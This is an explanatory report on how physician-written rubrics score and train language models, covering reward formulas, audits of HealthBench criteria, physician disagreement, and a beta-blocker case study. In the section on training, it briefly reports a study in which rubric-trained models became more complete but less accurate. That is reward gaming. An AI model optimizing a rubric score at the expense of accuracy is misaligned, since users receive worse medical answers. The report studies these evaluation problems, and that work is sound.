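# When expert rubrics penalize defensible answers that depart from the standard of care

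## How expert rubrics train a model, and what counts as a defensible minority answer

In work on language models, a rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring answers to one question. Physicians write the criteria for medical questions and lawyers for legal ones, and a second language model usually scores the answers. Developers first used rubrics to test finished models but now also train models on them, so a single criterion can change what a model tells its users. Experts often base criteria on a guideline or the consensus of their field, with good reason. But such criteria penalize every answer that departs from the consensus, including some that a competent expert could defend.

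One example is a Brazilian Portuguese case of acute chest pain from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics that OpenAI published in 2025. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) scored one answer to it twice, first with a machine-translated rubric and then with a version that Japanese physicians had adapted for Japan. The answer, from the model Claude Opus 5.5, told the user to call 119 for an ambulance and not to drive. It scored 0.51 on the translated rubric and 0.84 on the adapted one, although 21 of the 25 criteria produced the same verdict both times. Part of the gap arose because the translated rubric accepted only Brazilian emergency numbers, and 119 is the Japanese one. Another part is clinical. The translated rubric also penalized the answer for omitting advice to take aspirin, but the Japanese version did not, and a physician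 in Japan could defend the answer as written.

### How experts write and mark the criteria

HealthBench uses 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote, according to a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. *Health-SCORE* (2026), a project that tries to do the same with far fewer people, puts the time at 11 months.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how experts set the weights. The team recruited 182 professionals in law and finance. For each criterion, the expert chose one of six severity levels, then a whole number within that level. A weight of 8 to 10 means the answer fails if it doesn't meet the criterion, 4 to 7 means meeting it materially improves the answer, and 1 to 3 means it is a useful extra. Negative weights mirror these, down to −10 for an error that makes the answer invalid or harmful. Each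 criterion had to cover only one aspect, and most readers had to be able to agree on whether a given answer met it. A second expert reviewed and edited the rubric, and at the end an independent expert marked every criterion "agree" or "disagree". Agreement on validity was 93.9%.

That is a good result for catching careless rubric lines, but it is weaker evidence about minority views, since a reviewer who shares the field's consensus will approve a criterion based on that consensus. The severity scale also measures only how much a criterion matters, not how certain the expert is, so an expert who is guessing can write the same +8 as one who is sure.

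In medicine, physicians draw on clinical guidelines when they write rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese benchmark for which physicians wrote criteria based on the clinical scenario, the guidelines and local practice. Some rubrics refer to guidelines explicitly. For example, one of the criteria that *Health-SCORE* uses as a training reward requires the response to agree with the latest clinical guidelines for the condition.

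The grader then takes the criteria one at a time. In HealthBench, a language model receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion with its points, and returns a short explanation and a yes or no. If the criterion has several parts, all of them must hold for a "yes". For a criterion with negative points, "yes" means that the fault is present. Model graders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Akyürek and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.605 between GPT-4.1 and the experts, and 0.589 between one expert and another. But the grader does not check whether a criterion leaves room for another sound answer, so a more accurate grader will only apply a consensus criterion more reliably.

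### From marks to training

For training, the verdicts have to become one number, the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a normalized form:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{d} |w_k|}$$

Here *d* is the number of criteria in the rubric and *k* counts through them. The weight of criterion *k* is *w*ₖ, positive for something desirable and negative for a fault, and |*w*ₖ| is its size without the sign. The grader's verdict is *g*ₖ, which equals 1 if criterion *k* holds for the answer and 0 if it does not. The top line therefore adds the weights of the positive criteria that the answer meets to the weights of the faults that it avoids. The bottom line adds up all the weights regardless of sign, so *R* runs from 0 to 1. One adverse verdict on criterion *k* costs |*w*ₖ|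 divided by that total, whether the answer missed a desirable element or committed a fault. (HealthBench's own test score is slightly different. It divides the net points by the positive points available, so penalties can push a single case below zero.)

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints a training rubric that shows the size of the effect. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The rubric has seven lines with weights of 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and −1, which total 23 if the minus sign is ignored. One of the two "essential" lines requires a clear recommendation of about 150 mEq. The reference answer behind it appeals to standard practice and to safe clinical guidelines. Because no line gives credit for the argument, an answer that argues for a different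 first dose but satisfies every other line gets 18/23, or 0.78, under the formula above, while the expected answer gets 1.

*Rubrics as Rewards* was the early demonstration that training on such lists works. The procedure goes as follows. The model in training, which the field calls the policy, is in effect a set of probabilities over possible answers. For each question, Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 answers from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and had GPT-4o-mini score them. A reinforcement learning method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) then compared each answer's reward with the average for its group. It adjusted the model so that above-average answers became more probable and below-average ones less so, and the cycle began again with new questions. Nobody has to tell the model that a different bicarbonate dose is wrong. Answers with that dose score below otherwise similar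 ones, and the model gives them less often. (The later case of beta-blockers after a heart attack follows this through in numbers.)

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual aim of such training as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, *x* for a question, *y* for an answer that the policy π_θ produces, and *r* for the rubric reward, and 𝔼 averages the reward over questions and answers. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, normally the model before this training, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this change. The KL term slows the loss of a minority answer, but it can only preserve answers that the reference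 model already tended to produce.

On HealthBench, the best version of the method beat a judge without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. In a further test on 1,000 held-out HealthBench cases, the model scored 23.9% when trained on unaided ratings, 34.8% with physician-written rubrics, 35.9% with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers, and 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without them. Expert knowledge in the criteria evidently helps, which is a reason to keep using it. But HealthBench also uses physician-written rubrics, so a model that had stopped giving defensible minority answers could still show a gain there.

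Better grading also does not make up for problems with what a rubric includes or omits. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges working without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The study concerns failings that the rubrics did not cover, rather than minority opinions, but the same limit applies to both.

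### Guidelines, consensus and the standard of care

Clinical practice guidelines, consensus answers and the standard of care are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A clinical practice guideline is an organization's published set of recommendations for treating a condition. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, describe guidelines as consensus statements that professional societies, government health bodies and international organizations typically take years to write. The consensus answer is the one that follows from the guideline, or that most experts in the field would give, when the author writes the rubric. The standard of care is what competent practitioners would ordinarily do in the circumstances.

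A guideline is evidence of the standard of care but does not define it. Kaul and Khurshid point out that in American law, following a guideline may clear a physician of malpractice, while departing from one does not by itself establish malpractice. They conclude that an answer grounded in guidelines can be "merely defensible rather than accurate". They give two reasons why guidelines fall short of the best treatment for a particular patient. People write guidelines for other people to use, so the decision trees stay simple and don't cover unusual patients. Updates are also infrequent, because each revision brings many experts together in a formal process. On this account, the guideline answer is usually defensible, but a departure from it may be defensible too.

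Guideline bodies present some recommendations as firmer than others. Panels that use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a widely used system, separately rate the quality of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation. The quality of the evidence, also called its certainty, is high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel then lowers the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or too few patients, and can raise it for a very large effect. The recommendation is either strong or conditional (some panels write "weak"), depending on the evidence, the balance of benefit and harm, how much patients' preferences vary, and cost. When a panel makes a strong recommendation, it expects almost all informed patients to want the treatment,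 whereas with a conditional one it expects many to want it and a fair number to decline. American cardiology guidelines express the same two ratings as a class of recommendation from 1 to 3 and a level of evidence from A to C.

The two judgments don't always match, and panels sometimes issue a strong recommendation on thin evidence. A conditional recommendation leaves room for good care that differs from it. Both the strength of a recommendation and the certainty of its evidence can be lost when an expert turns it into a criterion that an answer either meets or fails. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark, makes the related criticism that HealthBench's criteria have no formal link to the hierarchy of medical evidence. *GAPS* instead generates criteria from authoritative guidelines through a GRADE-based process. That makes the origin of a criterion easier to check, but it also ties the rubric more closely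 to the consensus answer.

### Four reasons an answer can lose points

The simplest reason for a rubric to penalize an answer is that the answer is wrong. In one HealthBench case, a user asks whether an unknown herbal mix definitely cures migraines. No evidence supports a yes, so the rubric should penalize that answer.

Some criteria are erroneous, meaning that they were wrong on the evidence available when they were written. In the same herbal case, one criterion gave 2 points for stating concisely that the mix can cure migraines. Hisada and colleagues found others, including one that deducted 8 points for explaining how to keep a patient with severe chest pain safe and monitored until the ambulance arrived. Another rubric, for a breastfeeding woman on the antidepressant sertraline, gave 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip doses and deducted 10 for recommending the same without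 a psychiatrist's advice. That rubric combined several physicians' criteria without reconciling them. More than a third of the problems the team corrected came from defects in the original rubrics. Careful editing removes such errors, which hardly anyone would defend on a second reading.

A good answer can also lose points because the rubric's author did not think of it. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a system that writes rubrics automatically, reports an attempt to add criteria based on the differences between a model's answer and an expert's reference answer. The new criteria tended to turn the expert's particular choices into requirements, which risked penalizing other correct solutions. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 cases and an independent group of physicians grade the answers, which met about 34% of the criteria, or 10 out of 30. Much of the shortfall may be due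 to brevity, since few doctors would cover 30 points unprompted, so the figure doesn't measure how often physicians disagree with a rubric. It does suggest that competent answers overlap with an expert's checklist less than one might expect. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that rubric grading can also miss clinically important false statements when the rubric's author could not anticipate them.

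The remaining possibility is a valid non-consensus answer, which departs from the consensus but which a competent expert could defend on the evidence available at the time of scoring. The rubric's author considered this answer and ruled it out, or reasonably relied on a guideline whose writers had. One way to tell this apart from an oversight is to imagine showing the answer to the author. An author who had overlooked it would add a line to give it credit, but one who had ruled it out would leave the rubric unchanged, and a second reviewer would probably agree. More careful drafting does not help, because by ordinary standards nobody has made a mistake. The clinical cases below illustrate this problem.

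To be defensible, a minority answer must rest on evidence that other experts would recognize, or on facts about the patient that the general recommendation does not address. It is not enough that some doctor holds the view. Some defensible minority answers conflict with a contested criterion, on which informed experts openly disagree. Others contradict a view that nearly all experts share, and these need a stronger defence.

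### Defensible when scored, or later proved right

Whether an answer was defensible depends on the evidence at the time of scoring, even though a trial ten years later may determine whether it was right. In a medical reversal, for example, a better study finds that an established practice is no better than what it replaced or than doing less. A reversal can show that an answer was right even though it had little support when someone gave it, but such an answer was lucky rather than defensible. A well-argued departure from the standard of care can also turn out to be mistaken. In that case, the rubric's penalty moved the model in the right direction, although the rubric's author could not have known that it would.

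The date of scoring matters because rubrics stay in use long after they are written. Hisada and colleagues mention Japan's 2025 hypertension guidelines and its 2026 policy on catch-up HPV vaccination as the kind of material that criteria encode and that goes out of date. A criterion that was sound when it was written can penalize a defensible answer two years later.

Defining validity by later vindication is also impractical, because developers training a model today cannot know which departures future trials will support. A collection of famous vindications would also overstate how often dissenters are right, since it omits those whom later evidence refuted.

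For any clinical case, then, four questions need separate answers:

1. Why was the criterion reasonable when an expert would have written it?
2. Why was the alternative defensible at the time?
3. What would the rubric have charged for it, given the weight of the criterion and the total of all the weights?
4. What did later evidence show?

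## HealthBench: how closely physician-written criteria follow guidelines, and how often physicians disagree

Researchers outside OpenAI have examined the criteria of HealthBench and HealthBench Professional more closely than those of any other medical benchmark. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 companion to HealthBench, covers clinicians' own questions. Some researchers checked how closely the criteria match published guidelines, and others checked how often physicians disagree when applying the criteria. None of them counted how many valid answers the rubrics penalize, so the evidence on that point is indirect.

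### The two datasets

Physicians wrote most of HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations, but 34 "consensus criteria" apply across many conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows with search results. The 3,474 graded overviews came with 41,180 criteria, 85% of which were specific to one conversation. About 70% described content that an answer should include, and 30% described content that it should avoid. Each overview had between 2 and 48 criteria, with a median of 12.

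Conversation-specific criteria can name a drug, a dose or a threshold, so they are the most likely place for a guideline's detailed recommendations. The consensus criteria are more general. One, for example, is whether the answer is free of factually incorrect information. The published data on physician disagreement cover only the consensus criteria.

HealthBench Professional is smaller than HealthBench but uses the same grading method. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) describes 525 conversations with 1,135 criteria that physicians wrote and vetted. That is just over two criteria per conversation, so a single criterion usually counts for much more than in HealthBench. An answer that misses only one of two equally weighted positive criteria scores 50%, whereas an answer that misses only one of twelve scores 92%.

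Some of these criteria accept "at least one of the following", which already gives an author a way to credit more than one answer. (Dixit and Hosseini also split such lists into separate criteria and regraded the answers, an experiment that belongs with the proposed repairs.)

### Instructions to follow guidelines

*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) is a cancer benchmark that uses 282 questions patients and caregivers asked the helpline of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, a nonprofit. Oncology fellows, who are doctors in specialist cancer training, wrote 3,130 criteria for the questions with help from language models. Their written instructions called for rubrics that are "clinically accurate, and aligned with current clinical guidelines". The criteria also had to be simple enough for a pre-medical student to apply without expert judgment, so the grader has no room to credit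 a good reason for departing from the guideline.

One of the sample rubrics in the instructions is for a question about studies of high-dose vitamin C infusions alongside chemotherapy. Its twelve criteria are worth 44 points, including 10 for noting that the National Comprehensive Cancer Network guidelines, version 2.2025, do not recommend vitamin C. Because this criterion only requires reporting the guidelines' position, an answer could do so accurately, then argue that joining a trial is reasonable for this patient, and keep all 10 points.

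A second sample rubric leaves less room for disagreement. A family member asks how to confirm that a cancer has spread to the liver after an inconclusive biopsy. The answer earns 5 of the 45 positive points for stating that circulating tumor DNA, a blood test, is "not yet clinically useful for this purpose". An oncologist who argued for the test using newer evidence would not earn those points. The word "yet" suggests that the criterion's author expected the position to change.

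Editing a criterion for clarity can also make it stricter. One draft criterion read, in effect, that high-dose vitamin C has not been proven to improve outcomes in any cancer. Two model graders applied it to the same answer. One gave 0 points because the answer did not explicitly state the lack of proof, and the other gave 10 because the answer did not support the treatment. A third model then rewrote the criterion to require an explicit statement. This removed the ambiguity, but an answer can no longer earn the points by staying neutral.

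*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026), a benchmark of 47 women's health scenarios, scores every answer with the same 23-criterion rubric, which includes agreement with guidelines. An answer earns up to 4 points for aligning with guidelines and loses 2 if it fails to. It earns 3 points for citing or relying on a guideline and loses 2 if it does neither. Raw scores run from −58 to +92, so an answer that fails both items scores 11 points lower than an otherwise identical answer that passes both, or about 7% of the 150-point range. The rubric also awards points for handling evolving evidence and expressing appropriate uncertainty. A careful dissenting answer could earn these points, but so could one that follows the guideline, so they do not make up the difference.

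Maurya and colleagues had a good reason to score this. Twelve of their questions target factual errors and outdated guidance, such as the pre-2017 thyroid thresholds for pregnancy, and a model that repeats a superseded threshold as current is wrong. But this kind of criterion scores an answer that is ahead of the guideline the same as one that lags behind it.

Experimental evidence also suggests that such criteria catch errors. *When Rubrics Fail* includes a test on 490 pairs of medical answers, one correct and one containing a known falsehood. With a generic rubric, the criteria about factual accuracy and adherence to guidelines accounted for most of the separation between the two. With detailed rubrics, the useful criteria checked specific medical facts. On the hardest pairs, the chance that the correct answer outscored the false one (counting a tie as half) was 0.79. It fell to 0.66 when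 the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria, because ties rose from 3.6% to 39% of pairs. A developer who dropped specific criteria to protect minority answers would therefore miss many more plain errors.

### An audit of 1,135 criteria

Kaul and Khurshid checked every criterion in HealthBench Professional against guidelines and other authoritative documents. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to search for relevant passages, and counted a criterion as supported only if the model found a passage that backed it word for word. They inspected the results by hand, including every criterion the model had set aside as non-clinical.

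| Result of the search | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A guideline passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline contradicts the criterion | 28 |
| The guideline contains nothing on the point | 67 |
| The guideline acknowledges a lack of consensus or evidence | 9 |
| The criterion is not clinical (for example, formatting) | 150 |

Excluding the 150 non-clinical criteria leaves 985, and 881 is 89% of that total. Kaul and Khurshid reported a more cautious 86% because they assumed that up to 3% of the classifications were wrong.

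This is good evidence that the criteria and the guidelines largely agree. It is weaker evidence that physicians took the criteria from guidelines, since much of a guideline is ordinary good care that an experienced doctor would write down anyway. The counts also do not separate strong recommendations from conditional ones, or show when a criterion follows one organization's guideline but conflicts with another's.

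The two small categories are the obvious places to look for contested criteria, but they are hard to interpret. The 28 contradictions could come from physicians knowingly departing from a guideline, physicians making mistakes, or errors in the search. A 3% error rate alone would produce about 30 errors among the 985 criteria. The 9 criteria on points where the guideline acknowledges a gap are clearer cases, because the physician had to rely on judgment, but they make up less than 1% of the clinical criteria. The true number of contested criteria is probably higher, because experts also disagree about many recommendations that panels issued without acknowledging a gap.

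Kaul and Khurshid contrast the 86% with large studies of medical practice in the United States (McGlynn and colleagues, 2003) and Australia (Runciman and colleagues, 2012), which found that doctors follow guidelines around 55% to 60% of the time. They suggest that physicians given an abstract grading task may defer to official documents instead of drawing on everything they know. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that doctors may follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives, which could mean that they take a more individual approach when the stakes are personal.

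The suggestion is plausible, but the gap of roughly 30 points does not measure it, because the 86% is a share of written criteria and the 55% to 60% is a share of care that patients received. Patients miss recommended care because a doctor forgot it or never learned it, or because they could not pay or refused. Kaul and Khurshid accept that outdated training and lack of knowledge explain some of the difference. The 86% may also be high because a rubric is meant to describe a very good answer, and average care falls short of that. A fairer test would compare the criteria that a group of physicians wrote with how the same physicians treat similar patients. Still, the contrast shows that a model trained on these criteria learns something closer to the guidelines than to what doctors do, whether or not that is an improvement.

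### Criteria that models judge "misaligned or rigid"

Dixit and Hosseini instead looked for faults in the criteria themselves. They used a list of eight faults from *RIFT* ("Rubric Failure mode Taxonomy"), by Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026). Three experts had developed the list by annotating 85 rubrics for tasks such as following instructions, coding, creative writing and research. A rubric can be worded subjectively, bundle several requirements into one, require a factual check without the means to make it, be misaligned or rigid, omit an expected requirement, be easy to game, fail to separate good answers from bad ones, or score the same thing twice.

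The category "misaligned or rigid" is the closest to this report's subject. As Dixit and Hosseini applied it, the category covers criteria that grade the wrong objective, embed an incorrect assumption, or impose an unnecessarily strict or narrow requirement that the question did not ask for. Their main judge, GPT-5.4, put 65.4% of the HealthBench Professional criteria in this category. When they used five model judges and counted only the criteria that a majority flagged, the figure was 55.9%.

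For several reasons, this does not show that more than half of the criteria penalize good answers.

The judges agreed only weakly on which criteria were faulty. Dixit and Hosseini calculated the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of judges for each type of fault, and the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.30. If two judges each flagged 56% of the criteria, they would agree on 51% of them by chance. With a kappa of 0.08 they would agree on about 55%, and with a kappa of 0.30 on about 66%. The same models agreed well (0.74 to 0.88) on whether an answer met a criterion, so the problem lies in the fault categories or in how the models understood them.

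The category is also very broad. It covers both criteria with incorrect assumptions, which are errors, and criteria that are too strict, which might rule out a defensible alternative. It also includes requirements that the question did not ask for, which causes particular trouble in medicine. A patient with chest pain who asks about antacids needs to hear about emergency care, but a model judge could flag the criterion that requires it. The judge is just as likely to miss a flawed criterion, since it may share the consensus behind it, as a human reviewer may.

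Finally, Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that no clinician labeled any of the criteria. Human labels would help but would not settle every case. When Qi and colleagues' three experts applied their own list of eight faults, they agreed least on "misaligned or rigid" (80% of pairs, kappa 0.57). They found this fault in 63.2% of human-written rubrics and 20% of machine-written ones. This fits the idea that experts write narrower requirements than models do, but the rubrics were not medical and the sample was small. Every percentage for the human-written rubrics is a multiple of one nineteenth, which suggests there were about 19 of them.

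The two audits cover the same 1,135 criteria. Kaul and Khurshid found guideline support for 881 of them, and a majority of Dixit and Hosseini's model judges flagged about 634 as misaligned or too rigid. These add up to 1,515, so at least 380 criteria, or about a third of the benchmark, must be in both groups. If HealthBench Professional often penalizes valid non-consensus answers, many of the criteria responsible are probably in this overlap. But the overlap will also contain many sound criteria that the models flagged for no good reason.

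Finding out how many would require collecting answers that depart from these criteria, asking independent specialists which are defensible, and totaling the points the rubrics deduct. No audit described here did this.

### How often physicians disagree

If physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, a single physician's verdict is an unreliable basis for a reward. For HealthBench, 186 physicians graded answers against the 34 consensus criteria, and Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed the results in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The data contain 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

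That is weaker agreement than it may sound, because "met" is such a common verdict that physicians would often agree by chance. Two physicians who each marked a random 77% of cases as met would split on about 35% of them. Against that baseline, a split rate of 22.5% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.37. Agreement was somewhat higher in other projects. Zhao and colleagues had two oncology fellows grade the same answers on 424 criteria, with a kappa of 0.52, and the figure for pairs of experts in the law and finance benchmark PRBench was 0.59. Reviewers can disagree even about obvious errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, pairs of clinical reviewers (doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist) judged whether an error that the researchers had planted in an answer would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and they agreed on 81 of 117 answers.

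Borgohain and Mariathas then tried to trace where the variation comes from. They treated each verdict as a sum of four parts:

$$y = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + b_{\text{criterion}} + \varepsilon$$

Here *y* is 1 if the physician marked the criterion as met and 0 if not, and μ is the overall average. *a* is how strict or lenient the physician generally is, *b* is how easy or hard the criterion generally is to meet, and ε is the remainder. The physician accounts for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, the criterion accounts for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% is specific to the case.

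Not all of that last figure is disagreement. The model has no term for the quality of an individual answer, so the remainder includes variation from answers that both physicians fail as well as from those on which they split. A rough correction uses the variance within each pair of yes-or-no verdicts on the same case, which is on average half the rate at which pairs disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas put that rate at 0.22, which gives a variance of 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. So about 60% of the variation in verdicts comes from physicians who judged the same answer differently. The rest reflects real differences between answers and between criteria.

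Borgohain and Mariathas found almost nothing that predicted which cases would split physicians. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and excluding the seven most unusual physicians lowered the split rate by 0.06 percentage points. No medical specialty differed reliably from any other, and a model given the full text of the conversation, answer and criterion predicted splits no better than chance. Physicians agreed more on answers that were clearly good or clearly bad, but partly because quality was measured from the same verdicts. Dropping a few harsh graders or badly worded criteria would therefore not remove most of the disagreement.

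### High agreement can coexist with low accuracy

Kaul and Khurshid calculate that 91.2% of the judgments come from cases that exactly two physicians graded. When the two disagree, the data don't show whose view is more common among physicians. If a model's answer satisfies only one of them, the data can't be used to tell a poor answer from one that a minority of physicians would defend.

The same problem affects OpenAI's check of GPT-4.1, HealthBench's model grader. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with the physicians and concluded that it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. Kaul and Khurshid looked at what this means for the 5,105 cases on factual accuracy, in which GPT-4.1 and two physicians each judged whether an answer was free of false information.

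| GPT-4.1's verdict | Both physicians "yes" | Physicians split | Both physicians "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, accurate | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| No, not accurate | 221 | 208 | 205 |

The two physicians agreed with each other in 3,847 cases, or 75.4%. Comparing GPT-4.1 with each physician separately gives two matches when all three agreed and one when the physicians split, for a total of 8,018 matches in 10,210 comparisons, or 78.5%. By this measure, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

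Kaul and Khurshid assume for the sake of argument that the verdicts were right in the 3,380 cases where all three were the same. If GPT-4.1 was wrong in all of the other 1,725 cases, its accuracy was 66.2% and the physicians' was about 88%. If it was right in all of them, its accuracy was 100% and the physicians' was 78.5%. The table is the same either way, so the rate of agreement is consistent with a grader accuracy anywhere between 66% and 100%.

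Neither extreme is likely, and the range would be wider without the assumption that unanimous verdicts are correct. That assumption is weakest for non-consensus answers. If an answer contradicts a belief that nearly all physicians share, two physicians and a model trained on the same literature will probably all mark it as false, which will look like excellent agreement. All three said "no" in 205 cases. Most of those answers presumably contained errors, but the data cannot show whether a few were defensible.

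The table also shows that a grader can agree with physicians often and still be lenient. Both physicians found false information in 451 answers, and GPT-4.1 passed 246 of them, more than half. It matches individual physicians well overall because it passes most answers and most are accurate.

### Why genuine uncertainty did not raise disagreement

Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians did not disagree most where the medical evidence is unclear, although one would expect them to. In a separate group process, 711 of the conversations had already been labeled for whether they involved uncertainty and of what kind. Some had reducible uncertainty, meaning the user had left out information or phrased the question ambiguously. Others had only irreducible uncertainty, meaning the medicine itself is unclear.

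| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Only irreducible | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a split with the odds in cases without uncertainty, so 1 means no difference. For irreducible uncertainty, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 1.25, which is consistent with a small effect but not a large one.

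This complicates the argument that rubrics impose a single answer on questions that divide the profession. If physicians grade medically uncertain cases as consistently as clear ones, they may mostly agree about what a good answer is, and valid non-consensus answers may be rarer than its proponents assume.

The result probably has more to do with what the physicians were grading. They applied the 34 general criteria, which for an uncertain question may cover whether the answer conveys the uncertainty. Two cardiologists who would prescribe different drugs can still agree that an answer makes clear the evidence is limited. Borgohain and Mariathas's figures fit this explanation. Of the seven groups of criteria, those on hedging had the lowest split rate, at 19.2%, and those on seeking context had the highest, at 30.0%. To test the explanation directly, physicians would have to grade the same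 uncertain cases against conversation-specific criteria that name a treatment. None of the 60,896 judgments used such criteria.

The labels may also have excluded the most divisive questions. A case counted as irreducibly uncertain only if physicians had reached a consensus that it was. But in a controversy, there are often two camps that are each confident of their answer, and they might not agree that the question is uncertain. The cases in the table may therefore be ones where physicians agree that the answer is uncertain.

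The effect of missing information is easier to explain, because a physician who does not know the patient's age or other medicines has to assume something, and two physicians can assume different things. Among 3,230 cases separately labeled for context, physicians disagreed on 35.3% of those where the conversation gave too little information and 25.8% of those where it gave enough. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that fuller scenarios would reduce disagreement, which seems right, although the uncertainty labels together explain only about 3% of the variation.

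Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, but how much is unknown because no physician in the dataset graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies (Jackson et al., 2017) in which pathologists who re-examined a slide they had classed as atypical gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians grading chatbot answers are anywhere near as inconsistent, many of the splits in HealthBench do not reflect differences of medical opinion, and a split between two graders is a poor way to identify contested criteria.

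## Beta-blockers after a heart attack: what one guideline criterion does to a model in training

For about forty years, doctors have prescribed beta-blockers to most people who survive a heart attack. These drugs slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen. Since 2024, large trials have tested the practice in patients who also received modern treatment. The combined results show no clear benefit for patients whose hearts still pump normally, but American guidelines still recommend the drugs for them. An expert could reasonably write a criterion that requires beta-blockers for these patients, even though another expert could reasonably defend an answer that leaves them out.

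### Why the drug became routine

In a heart attack, or myocardial infarction, a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle, which dies and leaves a scar. Adrenaline and related hormones then make the injured heart beat faster and harder, which raises its need for oxygen and can trigger lethal rhythm disturbances. Beta-blockers occupy the receptors these hormones act on.

*Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence up to August 2026. The early trials showed clear benefits. In the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, 7.2% of patients taking propranolol died, compared with 9.8% of those taking placebo. In a Norwegian trial, 14.4% of patients taking timolol had another heart attack, compared with 20.1% of those taking placebo. A meta-analysis in the late 1990s found that long-term treatment reduced deaths by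 23%, and guidelines recommended lifelong treatment for every survivor without a contraindication.

Most of these patients had their heart attacks before doctors routinely reopened blocked arteries. Today a patient usually gets a stent, then goes home on aspirin, a second anti-clotting drug and a statin. Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues (2025) explain why this could matter in *Beta-blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction*. Patients whose hearts still pump normally have probably had smaller heart attacks with less scarring, so they are less likely to develop the dangerous heart rhythms that beta-blockers help prevent.

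Doctors measure how well the heart pumps by the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pushes out. An ejection fraction of 50% or more counts as preserved, 40% to 49% as mildly reduced, and anything lower as reduced. Beta-blockers remain well supported for patients with a reduced ejection fraction, but their use in other patients is disputed, especially in those at 50% or above.

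### What the modern trials found

REDUCE-AMI was the first large modern trial. Investigators at 45 centers in Sweden, Estonia and New Zealand randomly assigned 5,020 patients with a preserved ejection fraction to long-term beta-blocker treatment or none (American College of Cardiology, *REDUCE-AMI*, 2024). Two more trials followed in 2025, both of which also included patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction. The larger, REBOOT, ran at 109 centers in Spain and Italy (European Society of Cardiology, 2025). The other, BETAMI-DANBLOCK, combined a Norwegian and a Danish trial that had each recruited too slowly.

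All three trials were open-label, so patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug. Patients with another reason to take a beta-blocker could not join.

| | REDUCE-AMI | REBOOT | BETAMI-DANBLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,020 | 8,505 | 5,574 |
| Ejection fraction | 50% or more | above 40% | 40% or more |
| Median follow-up | 3.5 years | 3.7 years | 3.5 years |
| Main outcome | death or heart attack | death, heart attack or admission for heart failure | death, heart attack, unplanned artery procedure, stroke, heart failure or dangerous rhythm |
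| With the drug | 7.9% | 22.5 per 1,000 patient-years | 14.2% |
| Without the drug | 8.3% | 21.7 per 1,000 patient-years | 16.3% |
| Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.96 (0.79–1.16) | 1.04 (0.89–1.22) | 0.85 (0.75–0.98) |

The hazard ratio compares the rate of events with the drug to the rate without it, so a ratio below 1 favors the drug. REDUCE-AMI and REBOOT found no effect, and BETAMI-DANBLOCK found a 15% reduction in the rate of events.

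BETAMI-DANBLOCK is evidence for beta-blockers, but people sometimes overstate it. Nearly all of the difference it found came from events other than death, since 4.2% of patients died with the drug and 4.4% without it. The American College of Cardiology's *To β or Not to β* (2026) describes the result as reduced mortality and fewer major cardiovascular events.

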